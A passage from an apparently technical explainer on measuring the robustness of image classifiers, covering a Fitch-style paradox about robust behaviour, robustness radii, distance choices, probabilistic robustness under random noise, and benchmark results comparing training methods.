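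The argument for Moore-closure also has a gap, because evidence about a behaviour can be one-sided. A manufacturer might have excellent evidence that a network's "stop sign" labels are stable, but know little about how close its other outputs are to becoming "stop sign". Similarly, a medical test's positive results can be reliable even if many of its negative results are close to the threshold.

Moore-closure is also more demanding than it sounds when combined with the Robustness principle. If "not trickable" is trustworthy, it must be robust, so every input similar to a non-trickable input must also be non-trickable. In the small example with a range of 0.5, the input 5.5 is not trickable but 5.6 is, so "not trickable" is fragile at 5.5. Together, the two principles therefore rule out a boundary between trickable and other inputs, much as the Robustness principle alone rules out one between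 "stop sign" and other outputs.

Hornischer favours giving up Countermodels, because it is the principle that fails when the range may vary from input to input. But Hornischer also notes that one further condition on trustworthy behaviour would make Moore-closure fail instead of Countermodels, so this choice is not forced. The proof needs the two principles together, so we could also keep Countermodels for ordinary labels and drop it for compound behaviours such as "not trickable".

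### Repairs from the debate about knowability

Philosophers have proposed many ways to block Fitch's argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether or where it goes wrong. Hornischer leaves open whether any of these proposals would work for robustness. Several can be tried on the proof above.

In 1985 Dorothy Edgington proposed the weaker principle that if something is actually true, it is possible to know that it is actually true. We can know in our situation that we would be in pain if a dentist pulled out a tooth, so knowledge in one situation can be about another. Likewise, someone in a merely possible situation could know that the pebble in the actual situation weighs 31 grams and that nobody there knows this. The contradiction disappears because the person who knows is not in the situation that the knowledge is about. Timothy Williamson objects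 that a merely possible thinker would have no way to single out our world.

That objection does not matter for networks, since anyone can single out an input by listing its pixel values. But although the repair blocks the proof, it leaves Countermodels requiring nothing of the network. Countermodels would become the condition that if the network lacks p on the input 5.8, then there is an input on which it is robustly true that the network lacks p on 5.8. This is automatically true, because what the network does on 5.8 stays the same whichever other input we consider.

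Other repairs change the underlying logic. Intuitionistic logic does not allow us to infer p from "not not p", so it avoids the conclusion that for every truth there is someone who knows it. But it still implies that there are no unknown truths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For a network, this corresponds to the conclusion that no input is trickable, so changing the logic in this way does not avoid the unwelcome result.

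Paraconsistent logics tolerate some contradictions, so they could allow a label to be both robustly absent and not robustly absent on the same input. It is hard to see what this would mean for a network. A digital image has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible values, so once the range is fixed, either some image within it receives the label or none does.

Restricting the principle that every truth is knowable seems more promising. Michael Dummett applies it only to basic statements, while Neil Tennant excludes only statements that nobody could consistently know. Correspondingly, we could apply Countermodels only to ordinary labels, or only to behaviours that can be robustly absent without contradiction. Either restriction would block step 2. Critics of Tennant object that the only reason for his restriction is to avoid the paradox, and Williamson has constructed sentences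 that, he argues, satisfy it but still produce a contradiction. Tennant disputes this.

Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, tries to justify a restriction independently. Fan keeps the claim that every true proposition is knowable but denies that joining two propositions with "and" or "or" always produces another to which the claim applies. It applies only to propositions that a finite mind can grasp as candidates for knowledge. This excludes "p is true and nobody knows it", because knowing it would make it false. Fan also constructs a model with three situations in which every true proposition of this kind is knowable but one such proposition is unknown, so the claim that all such truths are knowable no longer implies that they are all known.

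The closest equivalent for networks is to reject Moore-closure, since "not trickable" joins two behaviours with "or". Fan's justification does not apply to networks, because whether a label survives a small change does not depend on what a mind can grasp. The argument from one-sided evidence would be a better reason to reject Moore-closure, because it concerns what we are entitled to trust.

### A different notion of nearby inputs

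In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) build on Hornischer's framework and do not dispute Theorem 2 or its principles. They criticize Hornischer's definition with a variable range, under which too many networks count as robust, as Hornischer also argues. They propose first picking out clear examples on which a label has to be robust, then defining "nearby" by these choices instead of by pixel distances.

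Their definition satisfies Factivity and the logical rules, so Theorem 2 applies to it. In one of their examples, a classifier receives eight images of handwritten digits. A person marks three clear 8s as a robust group, and the classifier labels only these three as having two clear circles. The label is robust on all three. Its absence is not robust on any of the other five images, even on a 7, because the person has marked no other group. The example therefore avoids triviality by violating Countermodels for an ordinary label.

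Pichler and Tagliaferri deliberately kept the example small. Marking two of the three 7s as a second robust group would restore Countermodels for the "two circles" label, but the label would still not be trivial, because the remaining images would lack it without robustly lacking it. Countermodels would then fail for "not trickable into 'two circles'", since those images are trickable but none is robustly trickable. Pichler and Tagliaferri next plan to add a measure of how robust a classification is.

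## Letting the range vary and measuring it: the robustness radius

A fixed range does not work near a decision boundary, because some change of up to 0.5 will change the label of an input only 0.1 from the boundary. One remedy is to let each input have its own range. Behaviour on an input is then robust if it stays the same within some positive range, however small.

### Some range at every input

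In the small example, the label "stop sign" now counts as robust at 6.3, where no change smaller than 0.3 alters it, and at 6.01, where no change smaller than 0.01 does. The same reasoning applies to every input above 6, so the label is globally robust. The label is not trivial, because 6 lies on its boundary.

The chain of small steps no longer leads to a contradiction. Robustness at 8 guarantees the label on every input less than 2 away, such as 7. Robustness at 7 guarantees it on every input less than 1 away, such as 6.5, and the next step might reach 6.25. The steps have to shrink near the boundary, so no finite number of them reaches 6.

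The general theorem still applies, and Hornischer shows why Countermodels is the principle that fails. Only the input 6 is now trickable into "stop sign", since the network does not output that label at 6 but does at inputs arbitrarily close to it. If Countermodels held, 6 would be robustly trickable, but then every input within some positive range of it would be trickable too. In general, the inputs trickable into a globally robust behaviour are those on its boundary, and they never fill a neighbourhood, however small.

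Under Hornischer's extra condition, behaviours with pinholes cannot be trustworthy, and Moore-closure fails instead. "Not trickable" holds on every input except 6, where it has a pinhole, so it is no longer trustworthy, although "stop sign" still can be.

This version of robustness also avoids the choice between L2 and L-infinity, because a positive range in one distance guarantees a positive range in the other. For two different images of 10,000 pixels, the L2 distance is between one and 100 times the L-infinity distance. So if a label stays the same under all changes smaller than 1 in L2, it also stays the same under all changes smaller than 0.01 in L-infinity.

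### Why almost every network passes

Hornischer points out that the new definition is too weak to be useful. Suppose a network answers "yes" when its estimated probability of a stop sign exceeds 0.9. Typical networks are continuous, which means that a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as we like. If the probability for some image is 0.93, there is a positive range within which it changes by less than 0.03, so the answer stays "yes". The same argument works for every image with the answer "yes", so this answer is globally robust. The argument doesn't depend on training, so even a network with random weights meets the definition.

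Whether a label counts as globally robust also depends on a detail that should not matter. Suppose a second network outputs "stop sign" when the input is at least 6, instead of when it exceeds 6. The two networks disagree only at 6, yet the first network's label is globally robust and the second's is not, because it is fragile at that input.

We could rule out uselessly small ranges, such as those below a computer's numerical precision, by requiring a minimum size. But that minimum would itself be a fixed range, with the same problems as before.

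### Closeness built from clear examples

The argument that every continuous network passes relies on measuring closeness by pixel values. Hornischer suggests that a notion of similarity closer to human perception might avoid this argument. Pichler and Tagliaferri attempted to provide one in July 2026, using groups of clear examples marked by a person. The robust regions are these groups, their overlaps, any unions of groups and overlaps, and the set of all images. A label is robust on an image if the image belongs to a robust region where the classifier gives every image that label.

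Pichler and Tagliaferri prove that this is the strictest choice compatible with what the person marked. Any label that is robust under this choice is also robust under every other system of regions that includes the marked groups, and those systems may count more labels as robust. At the other extreme, if every set of images were a region, every label would be robust wherever it appeared.

A manufacturer could use this method to require stable labels on clear stop signs while accepting mistakes on parking signs. But nobody can mark every possible picture of a clear stop sign, so Pichler and Tagliaferri suggest giving some training images the extra label "robust stop sign". The classifier then learns a core region inside the wider one. Continuous networks no longer pass automatically, but the core region has a decision boundary too. An attacker might be able to alter a picture of another sign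 so that it crosses this boundary and the classifier labels it a robust stop sign. The method also doesn't measure distances, so it cannot distinguish a label that holds only under small changes from one that holds under large changes.

### The distance to the nearest failure

Inputs 8 and 6.01 both pass the test of having some positive range, but the range is 2 at the first and only 0.01 at the second. It makes sense to report this number instead of only checking that it is positive. The robustness radius of a behaviour at an input x is

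r(x) = inf { d(x, y) : the network does not show the behaviour on y }

Here d is the distance and "inf" means the infimum, the largest number that none of these distances falls below. When there is a nearest input without the behaviour, the radius is the distance to it. The radius is zero if the network does not show the behaviour on x itself, and infinite if the network shows it everywhere.

This quantity has several names. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, 2016) calls it pointwise robustness. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) calls it the maximum safe radius, and *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) calls it the critical epsilon. In all three papers, the behaviour being measured is giving the same label as on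 the original input.

Comparing the radius with a threshold gives both yes-or-no definitions. Behaviour is robust with a fixed range of epsilon exactly when the radius is at least epsilon, and robust with some range exactly when the radius is greater than zero. The radius is less sensitive to details than these definitions. For example, at the input 8 it is 2 whether the network outputs "stop sign" only above 6 or also at 6 itself.

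The radius depends on which inputs count. In the earlier case where no realistic input lies between 5.7 and 6.4, the nearest realistic input without the label is 5.7, so the radius at 8 is 2.3 instead of 2. Ruan and colleagues allow every combination of pixel values, including images that no camera would take. A radius calculated this way can be smaller than the radius among realistic images, but never larger.

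### How the radius changes from one input to the next

The radius never changes by more than the distance moved. To prove this, take any two inputs x and y, and any input z without the behaviour. By the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). We can choose z so that d(y, z) is as close to r(y) as we like, which gives r(x) ≤ d(x, y) + r(y). The same argument with x and y swapped gives r(y) ≤ d(x, y) + r(x). Together,

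|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Along the chain from 8 down to 6, the radius of the label "stop sign" falls by exactly the length of each step.

| Input | Robustness radius | Robust with a fixed range of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | yes |
| 7.6 | 1.6 | yes |
| 7.2 | 1.2 | yes |
| 6.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| 6.4 | 0.4 | no |
| 6.0 | 0 | no |

The verdict switches abruptly between 6.8 and 6.4, but the radius shrinks gradually to zero. The chain therefore leads to no contradiction unless someone sets a minimum radius for passing.

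The inequality is also useful in practice, because the radius at one input gives a lower bound on the radius at nearby inputs. If the radius at 8 is 2, the radius at 7.6 must be at least 1.6, and we know this without examining 7.6 separately. The inequality holds for every network, continuous or not, since the proof uses only the properties of distance.

The radius of "A and B" is the smaller of the radii of A and B, because "A and B" fails at an input exactly when A or B fails there. Suppose the network also flags a picture for review whenever the input is below 9. At input 8, the radius is 2 for "stop sign" and 1 for the flag, so the radius for both is 1.

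The radius of "A or B" is at least the larger of the two radii, but it can be much larger, so there is no equally simple rule for it. For example, every input is above 6 or below 9, so the network always shows at least one of the two behaviours, and the radius of "stop sign or flagged" is infinite.

### Summarising many radii

Choosing between two networks requires a summary of many radii. Bastani and colleagues propose two, both based on a threshold epsilon. Adversarial frequency is the probability that an input has a radius of at most epsilon. Adversarial severity is the average radius of those inputs. They ignore larger radii because they consider a network robust enough on an input once the radius for that input exceeds epsilon. In their experiments, epsilon is 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

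In the small example, the test inputs 3, 6.3, 7 and 8 have radii of 3, 0.3, 1 and 2. For the input 3, the behaviour is to not output "stop sign". With an epsilon of 0.5, the frequency is 25% and the severity is 0.3. With an epsilon of 1.5, the frequency is 50% and the severity is 0.65. Confusingly, a lower severity is worse, since smaller changes are enough to alter the label.

Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on one particular attack. Researchers often train a network on adversarial examples from one algorithm and then test it with the same algorithm. When Bastani and colleagues did this with an existing algorithm, the network appeared more robust, but their own algorithm, which estimates the radius more accurately, showed no improvement. The network had apparently learned to resist one algorithm's examples without becoming more robust in general.

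Ruan and colleagues average the radius over a test set and call the result global robustness. Hornischer suggests using this expected radius, instead of the fixed epsilon, to measure how far one can trust a network. The average needs no threshold, but it does not show whether any single input is fragile, so it is much weaker than Hornischer's notion of global robustness.

The average can even improve while the most fragile input gets worse. The following table shows what happens when we move the boundary in the small example. The network labels all four test inputs correctly in each case.

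| Boundary | Radii at 3, 6.3, 7 and 8 | Average radius | Smallest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3, 0.3, 1, 2 | 1.575 | 0.3 |
| 4.65 | 1.65, 1.65, 2.35, 3.35 | 2.25 | 1.65 |
| 3.1 | 0.1, 3.2, 3.9, 4.9 | 3.025 | 0.1 |

Moving the boundary from 6 to 3.1 nearly doubles the average radius, because three of the four test inputs are stop signs and their radii all increase. But the input 3 is now only 0.1 from being labelled a stop sign. A boundary of 4.65 maximizes the smallest radius, although the average is lower than at 3.1.

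### Robustness distributions

Instead of a single summary, a study can report how the radii are distributed. Bosman and colleagues did this in 2025 for 12 networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. For each network they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding those that the network labelled incorrectly, which left 2,301 pairs of network and image. They measured changes in L-infinity and tried ranges from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. For each range, they used a program that can prove that the label stays the same under every change within it. The largest range with such a proof is a lower bound on the radius, and usually a tight one for these networks.

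The distributions show that which of two networks is more robust can depend on epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.012, which is common in research, a network named "net" was robust on 100% of the training images that it labelled correctly, against 93% for another named "relu_4_1024". At an epsilon of 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. "net" has fewer very fragile images, while "relu_4_1024" has the highest median radius of all 12 networks.

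Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of radii for training and test images. This suggests that radii from a sample can indicate how robust a network will be on new images of the same kind. They also found that the radii of the same images in different networks had an average correlation of 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, so an image that has a small radius in one network tends to have a small radius in others, with many exceptions.

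For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Such a distribution has many small values and a long tail of large ones, so more than half of the images have a radius below the mean. With at most 100 images per network, however, the statistical test could easily miss a moderate departure from this pattern.

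The pattern also seems to depend on the training method. Adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data, increased the radii in most cases, but most of the resulting distributions were not log-normal. For photographs of objects and traffic signs, the program often ran out of time or memory. On one CIFAR-10 network, it could not settle any range for 30% to 62% of the test images, depending on the training method. The results for handwritten digits may therefore not apply to the images a car has to recognise.

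### The radius that 95% of inputs reach

Kielhöfer and colleagues reduce the distribution to one number that reflects the fragile inputs. Their robustness margin is the 0.05 quantile of the radii, so 95% of correctly labelled inputs have a radius at least that large. Robust accuracy reports a share of inputs for a fixed range, epsilon, and the margin does the reverse. Someone still has to choose the share, but Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that engineers have experience in setting acceptable error rates and little basis for choosing an epsilon.

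They tested the measure on three of the 12 digit networks, with 1,000 images. To find out how many images an engineer needs, they repeatedly drew samples of 10 to 850 radii and used two methods to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the margin.

One method makes no assumption about the distribution. It sorts the radii and takes two of the smallest as the ends of the interval. For a sample of 100 images, these are the second and eleventh smallest. The method needed at least 200 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks. It did badly with fewer than 20, because even a random sample of 20 images has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of the most fragile 5%.

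The other method assumes a log-normal distribution and needed only about 100 images. One of the three networks had been the only one to fail the log-normal test in Bosman and colleagues' study. Even for that network, the intervals agreed with the margin that the first method gave for 850 images. This is encouraging, but it is a single case.

"Net" and "relu_4_1024" had equal margins, although the second had the higher median. The margin thus reflects the fragile end of the distribution better than a typical value does, but it is still unaffected by fragile inputs rarer than one in 20. For example, if 97 of 100 images have a radius of 0.1 and three have a radius of 0.001, the margin is 0.1. Requiring a larger share of inputs to be robust would account for the three fragile images but takes more data. Even a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including none of the most fragile 0.1%.

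### Easy and difficult inputs

All these summaries depend on which inputs are in the test set. In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) point out that even a perfect classifier has small radii near the border between two classes. The same network therefore gets a lower average radius on a test set with many ambiguous images than on one with many clear images. The smallest radius is even less stable, since removing one image can change it.

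They propose dividing each radius by a measure of how easy the input is, and averaging the results. This measure comes from the loss ℓ, which is close to zero when the network assigns a high probability to the correct label:

g(ℓ) = −ln(e^ℓ − 1)

For logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier with two labels, the ratio of r to g is the same for every correctly labelled input. In the small example, suppose the network calculates the probability of a stop sign as 1/(1 + e^(−b(x − 6))), where b controls how steeply the probability rises. At x = 8 the radius is 2 and g is 2b, and at x = 7 the radius is 1 and g is b. The ratio is 1/b for both inputs, so it does not depend on which one is in the test set. Giraudon and colleagues argue that the relation also holds approximately for deep networks.

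A serious drawback of the correction is that the score then depends on the network's confidence as well as its robustness. If we double b, the probabilities become more extreme and the score halves, but the boundary stays at 6, so every label and every radius is unchanged. Two networks that give every input the same label can therefore receive different scores.

### The choice of distance

The size of the radius depends on the distance used, although the existence of some positive range does not. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L2 radius can be anything from 1 to 28 times the L-infinity radius (28 is the square root of 784). If the L-infinity radius is 0.012, the L2 radius can be anywhere from 0.012 to 0.336.

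The choice of distance can also change which network has the larger robustness radius. Ruan and colleagues use a third distance, L0, which counts the pixels that differ between two images. For example, two simple networks might classify an image of 100 pixels, all with the value 0.7. One outputs "stop sign" when the first pixel exceeds 0.5, and the other when the average of all pixels exceeds 0.6.

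| Network | L-infinity radius | L2 radius | L0 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel above 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average above 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 15 |

The first network looks twice as robust as the second in L-infinity, because a single pixel must change more before its label does. In L2 it looks only a fifth as robust, and in L0 an attacker needs to alter just one pixel instead of 15. Both rankings are valid, since L-infinity suits a slight change in brightness across the whole picture, while L0 is a closer match for the effect of a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

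Pixel distances do not match human perception, so another option is to keep the definition of the radius and replace the distance. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses networks that generate images to define versions of the radius, frequency and severity with other distances in other spaces. The inequality for neighbouring inputs and the rule for "A and B" still apply if the new measure satisfies the conditions for a distance.

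## Measuring how often behaviour survives a random change

The robustness radius gives the distance to the nearest failure, however unlikely that failure is. A picture with thousands of pixels can have a tiny radius because of one combination of changes that a camera is very unlikely to produce. The probability of robust behaviour weights each failure by its chance of occurring.

### Why count failures instead of ruling them out

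Zhao considers a small risk of failure acceptable because many of the changes a network encounters in use are accidental. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, give the example of a self-driving car with imperfect sensors, whose errors are not chosen to mislead the network.

They also object that a worst-case test ignores almost everything that happens near an input. Suppose one network for diagnosing disease withstands every small change on 80% of scans, but random noise often changes its diagnosis on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random changes overall, even if it passes the worst-case test on far fewer scans. This is the right choice for random noise if the noise changes the first network's diagnosis more than a quarter of the time on that 20% of scans, because the network then fails more than 5% of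 the time overall.

Worst-case demands are also hard to meet. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a well-trained network that had adversarial examples within an L-infinity distance of 2/255 for more than 90% of ImageNet pictures. A drop of rain on the lens can change a picture much more than that. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes robustness to most changes instead of all, as a compromise between ordinary training, which leaves networks fragile, and worst-case training, which it describes as too conservative.

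Engineers in other fields already work with failure rates. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control, from systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Engineers measure failures per hour for continuous systems and the probability of failure per demand for on-demand systems. Safety standards limit these rates according to how much harm a failure would do. A probability for a network can be used in the same kind of calculation as the failure rates of cameras and brakes.

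Zhao warns that safety is a property of the whole system, and that nobody has yet established a rigorous way to calculate the system's figure from a network's. One difficulty is that failures can occur together. If noise changes the label in 2.3% of video frames, independently each time, the probability of three wrong frames in a row is about one in 82,000. But if dirt on the lens causes the errors, it affects all three frames, and the probability may be close to 2.3%.

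### The probability at one input

For a behaviour and an input x, the probability of robust behaviour is

P(x) = Pr( the network shows the behaviour on x + noise )

where the noise is a random change from a stated distribution. In the small example, the label "stop sign" survives if x + noise still exceeds 6. For normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, this gives

P(x) = Φ((x − 6)/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 1, the probability is Φ(2) = 0.977 at the input 8, as before, and Φ(0.4) = 0.655 at 6.4. It is barely above one half just past the boundary and approaches 1 far from it, but never reaches 1, because normal noise can be arbitrarily large.

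Many definitions avoid this by limiting the noise to a fixed range. If the noise is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, the probability is exactly 1 at the input 8. At 6.4 it is 0.9, since only disturbed inputs between 5.9 and 6 lose the label. The input 6.4 fails the yes-or-no test over the same range, but that result doesn't show that nine out of ten changes leave the label unchanged.

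Some papers measure how often the network gives the changed input the same label as the original, and others measure how often it gives the correct label. If the object at 6.4 is actually a speed limit sign, the network still labels it "stop sign" under normal noise with probability 0.655, and is correct with probability 0.345.

### Three sources of randomness

Papers use the term "probabilistic robustness" for measures that differ in what is random. In the calculations above, the input is fixed and only the noise is random.

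The choice of input can also be random. Robust accuracy, for example, estimates the probability that a randomly chosen input passes a worst-case test, without random noise. Other measures combine a random input with random noise. For the test inputs 3, 6.3, 7 and 8, normal noise with standard deviation 1 leaves the label unchanged with probabilities 0.999, 0.618, 0.841 and 0.977, which average 0.859. Two-thirds of the expected failures come from the input 6.3, so the average is a poor guide to the risk at any particular input.

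*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) uses a single random variable for the network's input. This variable could describe noisy versions of one picture or all the pictures that a camera takes in a year. The formulas are the same in both cases, but a 0.99 probability of robust behaviour refers only to noisy versions of that one picture in the first case and to the camera's pictures over the whole year in the second.

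Finally, the network itself can be random. A text-to-image generator, like a language model that samples its words, can give different outputs for the same input, so a different output after a change does not prove that the change caused it. Zhao describes a study that handled this by generating one set of images from the original text and another from a text with altered characters, then comparing the two sets statistically. The classifiers in this section do not have this problem because they always give the same label to the same input.

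### What the main definitions guarantee

Wang, Webb and Rainforth build on a measure that Webb and colleagues introduced in 2019. For a classifier f and an input x, it is

Pr( f(x + noise) ≠ f(x) )

The probability that a random change to an input alters the network's label is one minus the probability of robust behaviour for that label. It is useful to someone who has a particular input and knows what noise to expect, such as a doctor with one scan from a familiar machine, but it doesn't measure how robust the network is on other scans.

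To rate a whole network, Wang, Webb and Rainforth average over a random input X with correct label Y:

Pr( f(X + noise) ≠ Y )

Averaging over pictures and random changes gives the ordinary error rate on noisy inputs. This measure suits a manufacturer with many cars on the road, who bears the total cost of their errors. It is less useful to an individual driver, because an average survival rate of 99% could mean that every picture fails for 1% of the changes or that 1% of the pictures fail every time.

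Huang and colleagues return to a single input and ask for a yes-or-no verdict. Their network is ε-weakened robust at an input, for a range r, if

(volume of the ball of radius r where the label is correct) / (volume of the whole ball) > 1 − ε

The ball contains every input within r of the original, so the fraction is the probability of a correct label under uniform noise. Here ε is the tolerated share of failures, not a distance as in fixed-range robustness. In the small example, with ε = 0.1, the label "stop sign" passes at the input 8 for every range below 2.5, although the robustness radius there is only 2. At 2.5 the ball runs from 5.5 to 10.5, and exactly a tenth of it is not labelled "stop sign".

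The gain can be much larger for images. For a small CIFAR-10 network, a verifier could usually prove complete robustness only for ranges below 2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. At a range of 18.49, 70% of the test images passed with ε = 0.001. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the verifier gives only a lower bound on the radius.

The definition also applies to images that the network labels incorrectly. Huang and colleagues found that for 4.18% of the images that one CIFAR-10 network labelled incorrectly, more than 99% of random changes within a range of 52.86 produced the correct label. The robustness radius of the correct label is zero at all of these images. The definition can also accept several labels, so an engineer can measure how often a network fails to recognise a car as any kind of vehicle, without counting "truck" as a failure.

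Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid choosing particular test inputs or adding noise to them. They draw two inputs x and x′ from the distribution of real inputs and require that

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here f gives the network's numerical scores, ‖·‖ measures distance and k limits how fast the scores may change. If a network meets this condition, similar real inputs usually receive similar scores.

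Two nearby inputs can satisfy this condition and still receive different labels. Suppose the network in the small example calculates the probability of a stop sign as 1/(1 + e^(−4(x − 6))) and outputs "stop sign" when this exceeds one half. The probability never changes by more than the input does, so the condition holds for every pair with k = 1 and ε = 0. Yet the inputs 5.9 and 6.1 have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, so they receive different labels.

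Another problem is that the condition concerns only pairs of nearly identical photographs, which are very rare when the two are drawn independently. Mangal, Nori and Orso propose an algorithm for checking the condition but report no experiments.

Anderson and Sojoudi add a safety margin. They assign each output a safety level, which is negative when the output is unsafe, and look for the highest level that the output reaches with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, let the safety level be the amount by which the noisy input exceeds 6. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.05, the level is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355 for an input of 8 and −0.645 for an input of 7. This is useful when a controller acts on the network's score as well as its label, because it gives the minimum margin in all but the worst 5% of cases.

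### How much the answer depends on the noise

The main objection to all these measures is that someone has to choose the distribution. The table shows the probability that the label "stop sign" survives in the small example under four kinds of noise, all with a standard deviation of 1. (Laplace noise has a sharper peak than normal noise and produces extreme values more often.)

| Noise | At the input 8 | At the input 6.4 |
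|---|---|---|
| Uniform, mean 0 | 1 | 0.615 |
| Normal, mean 0 | 0.977 | 0.655 |
| Laplace, mean 0 | 0.970 | 0.716 |
| Normal, mean −1 | 0.841 | 0.274 |

Uniform noise does the least damage of the four kinds at 8, but at 6.4 it does more damage than normal or Laplace noise with mean 0. So no simple correction can convert a result for one kind of noise into a result for another. The last row could represent a dirty lens, which makes every sign look less like a stop sign. A one-sided change like this does far more damage than symmetric noise with the same spread.

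Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, accept this dependence and argue that it reflects reality. They contrast adversarial robustness, where an attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, with "real-world-robustness", the probability that a prediction stays the same under the changes that occur in a given application. Experts have to model those changes for each application, and for each input if necessary, because a temperature sensor, for instance, may be less accurate at high temperatures. Scher and Trügler conclude that no generic robustness score can replace this work.

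They compared the two measures on two small datasets, one of flower measurements and one of radar signals. For each test input, they found the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and used 10,000 random changes to estimate the probability that the prediction stays the same. The two measures gave partly different rankings of the inputs. They then changed how the noise in different features was correlated, while keeping its total variance the same. This changed the probabilities noticeably for the flowers but hardly at all for the radar signals.

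Adding a second feature to the small example shows how the direction of the noise can matter. Suppose the label still depends only on whether the first feature exceeds 6, and the first feature is 8. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.1 in the second leaves the label unchanged with probability 0.841. Swapping the two standard deviations raises that probability to almost exactly 1.

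Wang, Webb and Rainforth are less strict about the choice of distribution. They consider an accurate model of the noise usually unattainable, and recommend a distribution that covers every change of concern. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a network trained with one kind of noise also performed reasonably well under another. This supports using stand-in noise for training, but it doesn't show that a safety engineer could use the percentage measured with such noise as a failure rate.

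### Searching for the least favourable noise

Another response is to consider many distributions and report the lowest probability. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the infimum, over a set of permitted distributions, of the probability that the network gives the correct label. In the small example, if the permitted distributions are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation between 0.5 and 2, the lowest probability at the input 8 is 0.841.

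They search for the least favourable distribution with a second, smaller network that learns a mixture of several normal distributions. The table gives some of their results for L-infinity changes of up to 16/255, as percentages of the images that each network labels correctly without noise. The last column gives the results of a strong standard attack for comparison.

| Network and data | Uniform noise | Normal noise | Least favourable noise found | Attack |
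|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.36 | 89.08 | 74.53 | 0.00 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 91.48 | 86.51 | 58.65 | 0.02 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 95.17 | 92.26 | 53.20 | 0.00 |

Under uniform noise, the Tiny ImageNet network looks slightly more robust than the VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, but under the least favourable noise it scores more than 20 points lower. A comparison between networks can therefore also depend on the noise.

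This method still requires someone to decide which distributions to permit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that if every distribution within the range is allowed, the measure becomes the worst-case test, because the least favourable "noise" then always adds the same adversarial change. A distribution that a program fits to a network's weaknesses may also be a poor model of sensor noise, which doesn't depend on the network.

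The figures are also not guaranteed minimums, because the search can miss the least favourable noise distribution. Noise that may depend on the image should be able to do at least as much damage as noise that may not, since it includes image-independent noise as a special case. In one CIFAR-10 test, however, the search found noise that lowered the result to 73.25% when it could not depend on the image, but only to 84.17% when it could. The true minimum for image-dependent noise must therefore be lower than 84.17%.

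### What the first benchmark found

The field had no standard benchmark when Zhao surveyed it in early 2025. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides one, with 229 trained networks covering seven image datasets, ten network designs and 13 training methods. It measures the average probability that a correctly labelled image keeps its label under random noise, and the share of these images for which that probability exceeds a threshold.

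Their main finding is that adversarial training usually protects a network against random noise better than methods designed for that purpose. The table compares four ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform and changes each pixel by at most 0.03 or 0.1. The figures under noise are percentages of the images that the network labels correctly without noise.

| Training | Correct without noise | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, noise up to 0.1 |
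|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 61.65% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 96.59% |
| Adversarial, adapted to random noise (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 99.68% | 97.01% |

Wang, Webb and Rainforth had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. On noise of the strength used in training, networks trained with noise got 92.4% of the labels right, while adversarially trained networks got 88.1% right. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which images the two studies count. Wang, Webb and Rainforth count all test images, while *PRBench* leaves out those that a network labels incorrectly without noise, on the grounds that keeping a wrong label is not a merit.

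Multiplying the columns of the table gives the approximate share of all test images that a network labels correctly both with and without noise. For noise up to 0.03, this is 93.3% after training with uniform noise and 83.5% after adversarial training. For noise up to 0.1, adversarial training does better, with 81.0% compared with 77.5%. Excluding the images that a network mislabels without noise also means that each network is tested on a different set of images, and the less accurate network's set probably contains fewer difficult ones.

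The average again doesn't show how fragile some images are. Under noise up to 0.03, the ordinary network keeps its correct labels 97.64% of the time on average, but for about one in ten correctly labelled images, the probability of keeping the label is below 99%. After adversarial training, this is true of only one in 50.

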